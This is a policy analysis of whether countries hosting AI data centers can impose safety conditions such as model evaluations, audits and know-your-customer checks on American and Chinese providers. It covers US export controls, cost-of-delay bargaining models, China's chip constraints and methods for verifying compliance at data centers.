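# Can middle powers that host AI data centers impose safety conditions on both American and Chinese providers?

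## Who hosts AI computing, and what it would mean to set conditions

An AI data center houses the specialized chips on which companies train and run AI models. The United States has 5,427 data centers of all kinds, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. But American and Chinese companies also want sites elsewhere. Several countries that offer them, including the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Malaysia, have no world-leading AI company of their own. *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026) describes billions of dollars in pledges to Southeast Asia from American and Chinese technology companies looking for land and electricity.

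A safety condition is something a provider must do before a country will host it. A provider is a company that develops AI models or rents out the computing that runs them. The country that sets the condition is the host state, and the data center depends on its law, grid and permits. For example, a host state could tell one American and one Chinese company that neither may run a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) on its territory until the model has passed the same test. The test might measure how much the model helps a novice who wants to make a biological weapon. Other safety conditions could include a security standard for the building or a duty to report accidents. The companies might agree to a condition or build in a neighboring country instead, and their own governments might not let them agree. The host state is rarely the only state with a say over the building.

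### What a data center needs, and who controls it

The host country supplies land and electricity, which a provider cannot bring with it. GZERO Media (2026) reports that Malaysia has given over former palm oil land to data centers, some of which serve neighboring Singapore, where land and power are scarce and expensive. It also reports that Costa Rica can offer a grid that runs 98% on renewable sources. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) argues that computing does not move freely, because every new site needs power, cooling and fast network links, and a region short of these will struggle to run AI whatever software it has.

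Capital is more mobile, and Gulf hosts often have plenty of it. The Emirati investor MGX helped finance Stargate, OpenAI's data center project, and Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund backs Humain, which has plans on a similar scale. But ORF Middle East notes that both still depend on American chips and on the firms that operate the facilities.

Host countries have almost no say over the supply of chips. Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Stanford HAI, with Google and Amazon supplying much of the rest and China's Huawei a small but growing share. One Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. Most of the laws that follow the chips abroad are American because most of the designs are.

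A data center also has an operator, which runs the site or rents out its computing, and the operator has customers. Most frontier developers do not own the chips they train and run their models on, according to *AI Chip Owners*, Epoch AI's running estimate of who holds the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A data center's location does not show who its customers are either, because many of the largest systems are open to remote users through cloud services, as Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. A data center in southern Malaysia could hold American chips made in Taiwan, belong to a Singaporean firm and be used to train a Chinese model.

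*AI Compute Sovereignty*, a paper from Oxford and Aalto universities, separates three levels: how much AI computing is on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own it, and the nationality of the companies that supply the chips. Safety conditions require adding the customer as a fourth level, because the customer is often the one with the model. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) show how much territory and company nationality can differ across the whole supply chain. Swiss companies hold nine recorded positions in the chain, while Switzerland hosts one. Vietnamese companies hold one, while Vietnam hosts four. Liu and Turobov add that neither location nor company nationality is enough to establish that the government is in control.

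### How often the layers diverge

Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) provide the best count in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*. They reviewed 775 existing and planned data center projects in 123 countries outside the United States, searching public reports country by country until the third quarter of 2024 and recording who operated each project. Few reports gave the number of chips, so the team used the money invested, $360 billion in all, as a stand-in for computing capacity.

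| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese (including projects inside China) | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic (outside China) | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

Richardson and colleagues estimate that foreign operators account for about 53% of investment. They count Chinese companies as foreign even in China; without those companies' projects in China, the share is about 49%. The 36% of investment with no known operator creates more uncertainty. Depending on how much of it local firms run, the domestic share of total investment could be anywhere from little more than a tenth to nearly half.

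Only five countries (Chile, Kenya, Namibia, Norway and Saudi Arabia) had both American and Chinese operators. That count probably understates how many states could set terms for both blocs (each power together with the companies and partners tied to its technology), because it leaves out tenants. *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) reports that Chinese firms dominate the market for rented computing in Southeast Asia because they can use advanced American chips there that they cannot easily buy at home. Malaysia is not among the five countries, but it is one of the places where both blocs want to be.

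Two other findings have opposite implications for a host's bargaining power. Every AI project for which Richardson and colleagues could find information on the processors used American designs. But about 12% of all projects ran into serious delays, cancellations or trouble finding customers. The most common causes were a shortage of resources and political or regulatory problems in the host country. So hosts do hold projects up, but the review mentions no case in which a government stopped one because of what a model could do. In the Netherlands, the obstacle was environmental regulation.

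The operator's nationality matters because states claim authority in two ways. Under the territorial principle, a state may regulate what happens on its soil. Under the nationality principle, it may regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they are, and both the United States and China have laws that oblige their companies to hand over data stored abroad. Richardson and colleagues use these principles to estimate how much of the world's computing capacity American authority could reach. According to the Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, 54% of that capacity is in the United States. American operators run about 48% of the rest, which brings the total to roughly 76% (0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48). The same calculation for AI data centers gives 80%.

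Washington could claim authority over these shares, but whether it could control them depends on enforcement, agreements between governments and the company's cooperation. A host country faces the same limits, but has the advantage that its territory gives it grounds for authority over both American and Chinese companies, as long as both operate in its data centers.

### Middle powers, hedging and leverage

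In AI, a middle power is a state that has weight in markets, energy, capital or diplomacy but no company building the most capable models. There is no agreed list. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) describes AI middle powers as advanced economies with some way to gain a niche or leverage, and uses the G20 without the United States and China as shorthand. That list includes Saudi Arabia but leaves out the United Arab Emirates and Malaysia, two of the most sought-after hosts. It also includes Australia, Italy and South Korea, which in mid-2026 had no major publicly known concentrations of AI chips in operation, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a foreign policy think tank. A middle power is therefore not necessarily a host, and hosting is what puts a government in a position to refuse a site.

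Sources also disagree about how much influence hosting gives a country. The Carnegie Endowment argues that the countries hosting the buildout will shape who controls AI and how people use it. AI Frontiers comes close to the opposite view, arguing that every strategy open to a middle power requires access to computing, advanced systems and model weights (the numbers learned in training, which let whoever holds them run the model), and that middle powers control none of these. Carnegie's argument is about democracies as a group, including the United States, so it does not show that one host bargaining alone can dictate terms.

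Many hosts would rather hedge than choose a side, keeping useful ties with both rival powers so as not to depend on either. Chatham House's *The US–China AI race is forcing countries to reconsider* (2025) points out that many states have hedged for decades. Washington and the large American companies now press hosts to choose between American and Chinese technology, which suggests that their choice has value. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing in May 2025 that the race would depend above all on whose technology the rest of the world adopts. How much room hosts have to hedge depends on what the rivals want. If the rivals mainly want sales, AI Frontiers suggests, a middle power can balance between them and look for good deals. If they treat AI as a military asset, it will have to pick a patron and prove that it can guard chips and model weights against leaks.

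Leverage is the ability to win a concession by threatening to withhold something the other side cannot easily replace. In a discussion that mentions China's restrictions on rare earth exports, Just Security argues that dependence alone creates leverage. In the data center business, hosts and providers depend on each other. Without a deal, the provider loses time and money, and the host is left with an expensive building that has no chips in it. The side that a delay would hurt less has more leverage.

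### How American export control follows a chip

An export license is a government's permission to ship controlled goods abroad, often with terms on who may use them and how. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, licenses exports of AI chips. Its rules also cover reexports, in which a chip goes from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers, in which a chip passes to a new user or a new use within the same foreign country.

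The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, 2026, is the most far-reaching current example. A supplier now needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if it knows the site will provide a significant volume of computing to a company that is headquartered, or whose parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "aggregate TPP", a measure of computing power (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Garcia Herrero considers that low enough to cover almost any AI data center.

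If a data center takes on a large Chinese customer after the chips have arrived, its owner or operator must then get a license, even if it had no part in the original sale. Sites that already had such customers got 90 days to comply, which run out in mid-February 2027. Separately, exporters need a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the chips are for a company headquartered in the United States and the exporter meets the reporting requirements.

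Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, explains two provisions that close obvious loopholes. Ordinarily, a foreign-made product with only a little American content can be exempt from US export rules. That exemption does not apply to the new control on data centers, so the chips are still covered when they are built into a foreign server. The bureau has also kept the worldwide scope of its foreign direct product rule for advanced computing, which applies American export law to products made abroad with certain American technology or equipment. A chip made in Taiwan can therefore need US government permission before it goes into a data center in Malaysia.

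US export controls reach less far in practice than on paper. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The United States has responded partly by pressing host countries, which risk import restrictions, new license requirements and a lower standing in the US export control system if they tolerate evasion. Malaysia passed the US condition on to its data center operators the day before the rule took effect, when its trade minister said they should comply, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026).

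Even if the host government gives both companies the same test, the rule treats them differently. In Malaysia, the American company can receive chips without this license, while the Chinese company can rent them in large numbers only if the US government agrees, however well its model does on the test.

### Protecting the technology and protecting the public

Nearly all the terms described so far protect the supplier's technology. They set who may use the chips, how secure the building must be against theft, and which customers the operator must turn away. An earlier American program did the same. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), a foreign data center approved in advance could receive chips under one general authorization instead of a license for each shipment. To qualify, it had to meet strict requirements meant to ensure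 high standards of physical and cyber security, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. In January 2025 the bureau also added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models, but it never enforced that rule and has now formally withdrawn it. The 2024 agreement between Microsoft and G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, also placed most of its demands on the Emirati side. According to War on the Rocks, Washington has a general method in the Gulf of tying investment and computing capacity to safeguards, which lets it bring its partners into line with its own security preferences and crowd out Chinese platforms.

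A condition that protects the public focuses on the model. It might require testing the model for dangerous abilities before it goes into service, reporting to the host country when something goes wrong, or having a way to take the model offline. An American company that guards its building well and screens its customers carefully could satisfy the American rules of 2024 and 2026 while running a dangerous model and meeting none of these conditions.

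The two kinds overlap. A thief who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards, so securing the server room also protects the public. The bureau justifies its 2026 rule partly by citing the danger that advanced AI will help US adversaries develop weapons of mass destruction. A host could also use some of the same measures for its own purposes. For example, its health or interior ministry could learn as much as Washington does from the know-your-customer check, in which an operator establishes who a customer is and who stands behind it. But these terms give the host duties without giving it a right to examine a model.

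### Four tests for a host's conditions

A host can impose only those conditions a provider would accept rather than move elsewhere, and hosts compete with one another. A study of cloud providers covered in ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* found AI chips in 132 of 225 cloud regions, spread over 33 countries, 24 of which had the hardware to train models. A provider refused a site can also still serve the country's users from across the border. Some sites are worth less than they appear because they are exposed to attack. Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the Middle East on March 1, 2026, and Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) cites the attack in discussing which AI work belongs in which country.

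A host checking compliance can send an inspector to count buildings and read an electricity meter. But the inspector can't find out which model is running, or whether it is the version that passed the test, unless the operator or the developer grants access.

A host that sets safety conditions risks retaliation it may not be able to withstand. The November rule penalizes states that tolerate evasion, and a safety test is not evasion, but the episode shows what penalties Washington could impose on a host whose demands annoy it. Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* argues that whoever controls the computing can disregard a host's rules just when they matter most, unless the host has some capacity of its own to fall back on.

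To bind both American and Chinese providers, a host country's safety conditions would have to apply to whoever runs a model in its territory. Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their strongest models, and anyone with enough computing power can run such an open-weight model without the developer's help. If the conditions applied only to developers that sign a contract for a site, they would cover an American company with a closed model but not a Chinese model that a local firm had downloaded, even if they were worded identically for both countries.

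## What a host can withhold, and what it is worth

A host government can delay a data center, charge more for its electricity, deny it public money, or revoke the permits of an operating site. The government's leverage from each threat depends on how much carrying it out would cost the provider. In June 2026 the Carnegie Endowment published a detailed attempt to estimate several of these costs.

### The price of a late opening

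*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) models the same hypothetical data center in ten countries. The data center draws 100 megawatts (MW), which is large but only about a tenth of the biggest AI cluster running in March 2026. A big cloud company pays for it with its own cash, fills it with Nvidia's Blackwell chips and replaces them every four years. The researchers estimated revenue from rental prices, subtracted construction, equipment, electricity, staff and taxes over twelve years, and added the value of the business after that. They discounted everything at 6% a year. By this estimate, an American site was worth roughly $10 billion. The researchers then varied one input at a time.

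| Change to a 100 MW site in the United States | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| Opening 3 months late | $178 million |
| Opening 6 months late | $353 million |
| Opening 1 year late | $543 million |
| Opening 18 months late | $877 million |
| Electricity 25% dearer | $110 million |
| Electricity 100% dearer | $441 million |
| No state tax incentives | $338 million |

Opening a year sooner is worth more to the company than avoiding a doubling of its power price. According to the researchers, the finances of a one-gigawatt site are similar because most costs rise in proportion to capacity. A year's delay there would cost more than $5 billion.

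Nearly all of the one-year figure comes from the discount rate. At 6%, delaying a $10 billion business by a year reduces its present value to $10 billion ÷ 1.06, a loss of $566 million. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that a developer with earlier access to computing can build better models, win more customers and use those models in its own research. The $543 million leaves out most of that advantage, so it is probably too low for a frontier developer. It would be too high if demand for AI fell short of expectations, since a 5% change in revenue changes the site's value by about 8.5%.

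The consultancy CRA (2025) estimated that a large cloud company would pay almost 25% more for energy to open a year sooner, whereas the Carnegie researchers think it should pay at least double. CRA's premium is $450 per kilowatt, or $45 million for 100 MW, about a twelfth of the Carnegie figure. The two probably had different buildings in mind, and a more expensive building loses more by standing idle. CRA assumed a capital cost of about $12 million per MW, while Accenture's *The new playbook to energize AI data center development* (2026) puts a 100 MW facility at $3.4 billion to $5.5 billion, or $34 million to $55 million per MW.

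Countries differ widely in how fast they can connect a site. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that going from project approval to first operation takes 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. Their ranking of countries by value follows these times closely, with the Emirates first, about 3.5% ahead of the United States. The United States would drop from second place to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India, if its projects took a year longer, and would rise to first if they took nine months less. India could move from fifth to second if its projects took a year less.

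The researchers have moderate-to-low confidence in the build times outside the United States, and the Emirati figure depends heavily on one project, Stargate UAE. The model does not include Saudi Arabia or Malaysia.

A government can withhold a quick grid connection only if it controls how fast sites are connected. Emirati officials can tell state-owned utilities to put AI sites first. In most other countries, a utility has to work through grid studies and a queue of competing requests, so a minister who promises a quick connection may be unable to deliver it. For governments that can shorten the wait, Phillips-Robins and colleagues recommend giving priority to projects that meet set criteria, such as clean energy, payment for grid upgrades or willingness to cut consumption when the grid is short of power. None of their examples concerns what a model can do, but a host could add a model evaluation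 to the criteria.

### Electricity, capital and permits

Cheap electricity gives a host less leverage than it might seem to. Electricity takes up less than 5% of annual revenue at the American site in the model, and the investment firm New Street Research estimates that annual depreciation on chips and servers is about seven times the power bill. Raising the electricity tariff by a quarter would cost the provider $110 million, less than a three-month delay in connecting the site to the grid.

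Providers can avoid waiting for a slow grid connection by burning gas on site. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that a data center in the United States can start operating in 18 months this way, compared with 30 months with a grid connection. But buyers of large turbines now wait two to three years or more, and on-site power is hard to run at gigawatt scale. The host also still decides whether to allow the turbines.

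The value of a host's capital depends on who needs it. America's biggest technology companies will spend some $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, mostly from their own profits, and don't need Gulf money. Several frontier developers do rely on private capital, and Brookings notes that Emirati and Saudi state investors have bought stakes in AI infrastructure as a result. But there are other possible sources of capital, such as Norway's government pension fund, which is twice the size of Saudi Arabia's state fund. Unlike land and power, capital can be used abroad. The Emirati investor MGX is backing a data center venture in France worth more than $30 billion, and it could in principle ask for a safety condition there as well as at home.

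Land accounts for about 1% of the capital cost of an AI data center and permit fees for a fraction of that, so before construction a permit is worth the time it saves. Once the site is running, the permit protects its revenue, which is nearly $200 million a month for 100 MW of new chips. A forced shutdown loses that revenue while chips the owner has already bought grow older, whereas a late opening only postpones the revenue, along with most of the spending. One month of closure could therefore cost more than opening three months late, at least while the chips are new. As they age, monthly revenue could fall into the tens of millions.

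### When a provider would accept

A provider accepts a safety condition if the cost of complying (C) is less than the cost of moving to its next-best site (M), which is the sum of the costs of delay, more expensive power and replacing capital. The host can credibly threaten to refuse the project only if its loss from refusing (R) is less than the condition's value to it (V). The host can therefore impose the condition when C < M and R < V.

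The numbers that follow are an illustration and describe no real deal. Suppose a provider wants a 100 MW site, and its next-best country would open six months later and charge 25% more for power. Using the American figures, that costs $353 million and $110 million. Suppose also that the host's sovereign wealth fund had offered $1 billion, and that other lenders would charge two percentage points more. The extra $20 million a year for twelve years, discounted at 6%, comes to $168 million. Then:

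M = 353 + 110 + 168 = $631 million

The cost of an evaluation, C, is harder to estimate because outside assessors generally work under individually negotiated, confidential contracts, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI developers. Suppose a thorough audit costs $5 million a year. Over twelve years, discounted in the same way, C is $42 million, a fifteenth of the cost of moving. Even at ten times the price, C would be $419 million and the provider would stay.

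Waiting for the results of a safety audit could cost a provider more than the audit itself. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists public statements on how long outside evaluators get with a model before release. The list was compiled by an AI model and spot-checked. For models from 2025 and 2026, the reported times range from three working days to about four weeks. The European Union's code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most such tests. If a host kept a finished site closed for a month while evaluators worked, the provider would lose about $59 million, a third of the cost of a three-month delay and more than the $42 million assumed for audits. The host could avoid this delay by having the model tested during construction.

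C also includes risks that nobody has priced. The model might fail the test, other hosts might copy the demand with slightly different tests, and the developer may worry about what evaluators learn. In the illustration, these risks would have to add up to almost $590 million before the provider left.

Under CRA's lower estimate, a six-month delay would cost the provider only about $22 million. If the other country matched the host on power and capital, the provider would then move rather than pay $42 million for audits. At a gigawatt site, the delay would cost ten times as much, while the price of an audit would hardly change, because auditors examine a developer and its models rather than a building. CRA's figure for six months would rise to $225 million, and the provider would stay.

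Suppose a project would bring the host $400 million in taxes, rent and wages, but refusing it would cost the host only $100 million because another tenant would take the same power a year later. The host's threat to refuse is credible if the safety condition is worth more than $100 million to it. A government may find this hard to claim, because a provider it turns away can still serve its citizens from across the border, and the safety test then protects them only if the provider takes it anyway. The host may also overestimate how many of its other applicants would build. Industry insiders told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that two-thirds of data center power requests disappear when developers have to pay to stay in the queue.

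### The government that can stop the chips

When only the host and the provider are involved, the host loses nothing by asking for an evaluation, and it gets one if the provider would rather comply than move. That changes when a third government controls the chips. Suppose the host has ten such projects, worth $4 billion to it in total, and thinks there is a 10% chance that Washington will respond to the demand by stopping chips for all of them. Asking then has an expected cost of $400 million, even if the provider is willing to comply, so a condition worth $150 million to the host is no longer worth demanding.

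The 10% is invented, and the real chance would depend on what the host required. Washington has little reason to punish a host for requiring guards and access logs, since it requires similar things. It might object strongly to foreign inspectors examining an American company's unreleased model. If Washington forbade the company to cooperate, the company would lose its chips if it complied with the host, and no advantage in speed or power could make up for that. Chips and other computing equipment make up 70% to 80% of a site's capital cost.

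The US government can also limit how much hosting there is to bargain over. *AI Geoeconomics* (Collins and Bronk, 2025) describes a January 2025 rule that would have required American data center companies to keep at least half their computing capacity in the United States and no more than a quarter outside a list of close partners. The Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Malaysia were not on the list, so they would have had to compete for a share of that quarter, however quickly they could supply power. The Trump administration rescinded the rule before it took effect.

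When the American government wants the same condition as the host, its threat to cut off chips helps the host. But the provider would then have had to comply anyway, so it is hard to credit the host with imposing the condition.

### How leverage changes over time and with the type of work

Before construction, a provider can compare countries, and hosts bid against one another. Within the United States, Brookings argues, secretive site selection also pits localities against each other and limits their leverage. The chips usually arrive at the end of construction, so even a half-finished site ties up only a small part of the investment.

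The host's bargaining position improves once the chips are in place. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that a government can more easily regulate, inspect and bargain with a company that has sunk capital on its territory than with one serving it remotely. The owner could ship the chips elsewhere, but it would have to find another building with power and might need an American license to move them.

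This advantage fades as the hardware ages. After about four years, the owner has to decide whether to buy new chips for the same building, and the American government has to decide whether to allow their export. The site also becomes smaller relative to the largest data centers. Since August 2024, the capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI. If that continued, a site that matched the record on opening day would have one-sixteenth of the record capacity 28 months later. A host that adds new terms after the company has built will also have to justify them to the next investor. It would do better to write the condition into the original permit, when the provider can still factor in its cost, and use its stronger position later to enforce it.

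A host's leverage also depends on whether its data centers train models or answer users' queries. A provider can train a model almost anywhere with enough power, so a host that wants training runs is competing with most of the world and has mainly speed and scale to offer. Once a large training cluster is running, though, rebuilding it elsewhere is expensive and slow. Answering queries (inference) benefits from being near the users. Brookings treats this as a reason to put computing abroad, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues say that response delay is not a significant factor in most AI use today, although it could become one for self-driving cars, industrial robots and live translation. At present, a provider can often answer a country's queries from a neighboring country.

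A host can require by law that some computing be done within its borders, as many countries already do through privacy and data rules. A provider then cannot serve the affected customers from a neighboring country. This gives a country with a large economy some leverage, even if its grid is slow to connect new data centers. It gives less leverage to a small country that hosts computing mainly for users elsewhere.

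### Structural leverage, drones and the option of building at home

Brookings makes the strongest claim for hosts in its scoping paper of August 2026. It argues that if significant parts of the American AI industry come to depend on facilities abroad, the host states may acquire structural leverage over American technological and economic decisions, which they could use in a diplomatic dispute or a crisis. The cost of relocating would make that leverage hard to undo. Brookings compares the danger to the concentration of chipmaking in Taiwan, though it doubts that data centers will ever become as concentrated. Phillips-Robins and colleagues similarly compare large hosts to members of OPEC, the oil exporters' group. They argue that a country or bloc with even a single-digit percentage of the world's supply could probably do real damage if it could credibly take that share offline.

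Both arguments depend on a scale that hosts have not reached. In 2025 about three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing was in the United States. The Gulf countries together produced just over 800 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, compared with 4,300 in the United States. AI data centers worldwide are on course to use hundreds of terawatt-hours a year by 2030. Brookings offers no estimate of how much computing would have to move to give hosts serious leverage.

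Iranian drone strikes in March 2026 gave an idea of what happens when a provider loses a few sites. Drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and another landed near a third in Bahrain and damaged it. The strikes caused structural damage and cut power, and fire suppression systems added water damage. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) reported that the disruption nevertheless appeared localized and limited. Amazon told customers to move their work to other regions and direct traffic away from both countries. It warned that recovery would be prolonged, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Three weeks later, drone activity disrupted its Bahrain service again, according to Arab News' *Amazon's cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* (2026).

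The strikes on three ordinary cloud facilities took more capacity offline at once than most hosts would dare to, and Amazon's customers elsewhere barely noticed. A host that threatened to close a site of this kind would be threatening a loss that Amazon has already shown it can survive. Customers could not, however, have moved a large training run out of a frontier cluster so easily.

The strikes also made building in the Gulf more expensive. By one estimate, war insurance there rose nineteenfold, to $5 million for $100 million of coverage. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled a short war, with a six-month delay and an insurance premium of 0.5% of capital cost a year, and a prolonged one, with a year's delay and a premium of 1%. Even the higher premium is only a fifth of the rate quoted after the outbreak. The table compares an Emirati site with an American one in each case, converting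 percentages to dollars at $10 billion per site. The second row adds the cost of a one-year delay to the Emirati advantage in the first.

| Scenario | Emirati site compared with an American one, 100 MW |
|---|---|
| No war, American projects on schedule | $350 million better |
| No war, American projects a year slower | about $890 million better |
| Short war | $170 million worse |
| Prolonged war | $780 million worse |

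In the first two rows, a provider could tolerate an Emirati safety condition that cost it $42 million. In the other two, it would prefer an American site even without the condition, if it could get one.

It is becoming less certain that a provider can get a site in the United States. Data centers used about 4.7% of American electricity in 2024 and could use between 9.5% and 15.3% by 2030, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory figures cited by Fortune (2026). In April 2026, Maine's House of Representatives passed a bill to halt the construction of large data centers until November 2027. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Big Tech's Data Center Assumptions Are Unraveling* (2026) treats that vote and the drone strikes in the Gulf as setbacks to the same plans. American moratoriums increase a foreign host's leverage by making its sites more valuable, while drone strikes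 reduce it.

### What Chinese companies need from a host

Most of what a host can withhold is worth almost nothing to a Chinese provider. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) identifies electricity as the area where China leads. China generated nearly two and a half times as much as the United States in 2024, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues judge that it has more than enough power and land to run every chip it can plausibly make. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts over 24 gigawatts of data centers in China, against 56 in the United States, and estimates that building 100 MW in China takes 12 months. The Carnegie figure for the Emirates is 22 months, though the two figures may not measure from the same starting point. A fast grid connection in Abu Dhabi or Johor would be worth little to a company that can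 get one sooner at home.

Chinese companies are short of chips. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate the power capacity of the Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centers. They then used Huawei's sales to infer which chips it probably holds. They estimated 286 MW of capacity and computing power equal to about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much computing power. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to stay far behind until at least 2028.

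The gap in total supply is wider still. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. The main constraint for now is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside an AI processor. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its entire domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. Huawei's chips are also less powerful. An Ascend 910C does about 0.76 times the work of an Nvidia H100 and an Nvidia B300 about 2.5 times, so a company needs more than three 910Cs to replace one B300. The software for Chinese chips is buggy and poorly documented, and Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training, when they can get them, for at least the next few years.

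The most valuable thing a foreign host can offer a Chinese company is access to a data center with American chips, which is why so many already rent computing in Southeast Asia. In the model, M for such a company is the difference between training on Nvidia's hardware and training on whatever Huawei can spare. That could be worth far more than a six-month delay, so the company would probably accept a demanding evaluation. But under the American rule of November 2026, the host can no longer promise a big Chinese customer computing in return for passing the evaluation.

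Chinese companies want customers abroad, which Washington does not supply. A host can make access to its market conditional on an evaluation of the model, whichever chips it runs on. Collins and Bronk expect better Chinese chips to narrow the American lead in overseas data centers, above all for answering queries.

American export policy could bring that about sooner. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Chinese developers would then need foreign data centers less. But Chinese cloud companies could build data centers around the world to compete with American ones, and a host in Southeast Asia or the Gulf would have a second supplier to turn to if the first objected to its terms.

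## What a host can require and check at a data center

A host with enough leverage to impose a condition still needs a way to tell whether the provider is meeting it. The table lists six possible conditions, from easiest to hardest to check.

| Condition | What the host can see | What it cannot see | Who has to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical and cyber security | Guards, locks, chip identifiers, results of test break-ins | A theft by an insider or over the network | Operator |
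| Know-your-customer checks | Contracts, payments, company registers | The real user behind a shell company or reseller | Operator, foreign registers |
| Reports of large training runs | Power use, chip counts, hours rented | Work at other sites, what the model learned | Operator, customer |
| Incident reports | Harm on its own territory | Accidents in the developer's own tests | Developer |
| Evaluation before a model is served | Test results | Abilities the test missed, later changes to the model | Developer, evaluator |
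| Outside audit | The auditor's report | Anything the company kept from the auditor | Developer, auditor, perhaps the developer's government |

### Security and customer records

Physical security is the easiest to check because the building is on the host's territory, and the host can make access for inspectors a condition of the permit. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes how visiting inspectors could compare the identifiers on the chips with the declared inventory, check that the operator follows the required security rules, and read the records of large training runs. Inspectors could also stay on site permanently to catch tampering as it happens.

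Network security is harder to inspect because the operator changes its software constantly and engineers in another country may have remote access to the machines. Specialists hired by the host can prove that a weakness exists by breaking in, but a failed attempt is only weak evidence that the network is secure. The host's telecom companies can measure how much data enters and leaves the building, but encryption hides its contents. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. If a terabyte left overnight, the host would have to ask the operator whether it was a stolen model or a routine backup.

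A host can run a know-your-customer check by comparing the operator's contracts and payment records with the host's own company register. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) lists identity checks among the jobs a cloud company could do for regulators, along with keeping records, classifying customers' work and adding up the computing they use. The check works poorly against a customer that hides behind other companies. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes, for treaty verification, that a cloud company's many customers could all be one actor splitting up its work.

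Customer checks also miss a company that trains its own models in its own data center, because there is no customer to check. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), an early proposal for such checks, suggests that large technology companies could keep the same records of their internal computing use. A host would need to extend record-keeping to internal use wherever the data center's operator is also the developer.

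### Detecting a large training run

By counting chips, a host can work out the largest training run a site could hold. Meta trained its biggest Llama 3 model on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026). An H100 can do roughly 10^15 operations a second, so in 60 days (5.2 million seconds) such a cluster could do at most:

16,000 × 10^15 × 5.2 million ≈ 8 × 10^25 operations

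At a more realistic 40% of full speed, the site would do about 3 × 10^25 operations in two months. If the host required a report for any run above 10^26 operations, it would know without asking anyone that this site could not reach the threshold in that time. At a larger site, the host would have to find out what the chips were doing.

Cloud companies already collect much of the evidence a host could use, because they need it to bill their customers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists the type of chip, the hours used, how the chips are connected, their power draw and their network traffic. Software has used data like these to identify AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. But the operator keeps the records and could falsify them.

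An electricity meter that takes readings often enough gives the host its own evidence of whether a data center is running training or inference. A monthly bill would not show this, because the two need similar amounts of power and differ in how their power use varies over time. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* describes training as thousands of chips running near full power for days or months, which makes the load steady from hour to hour, like a factory's. At shorter intervals, the load changes in a regular pattern because the chips stop together to exchange results or save their progress. The load from inference rises and falls irregularly with users' requests.

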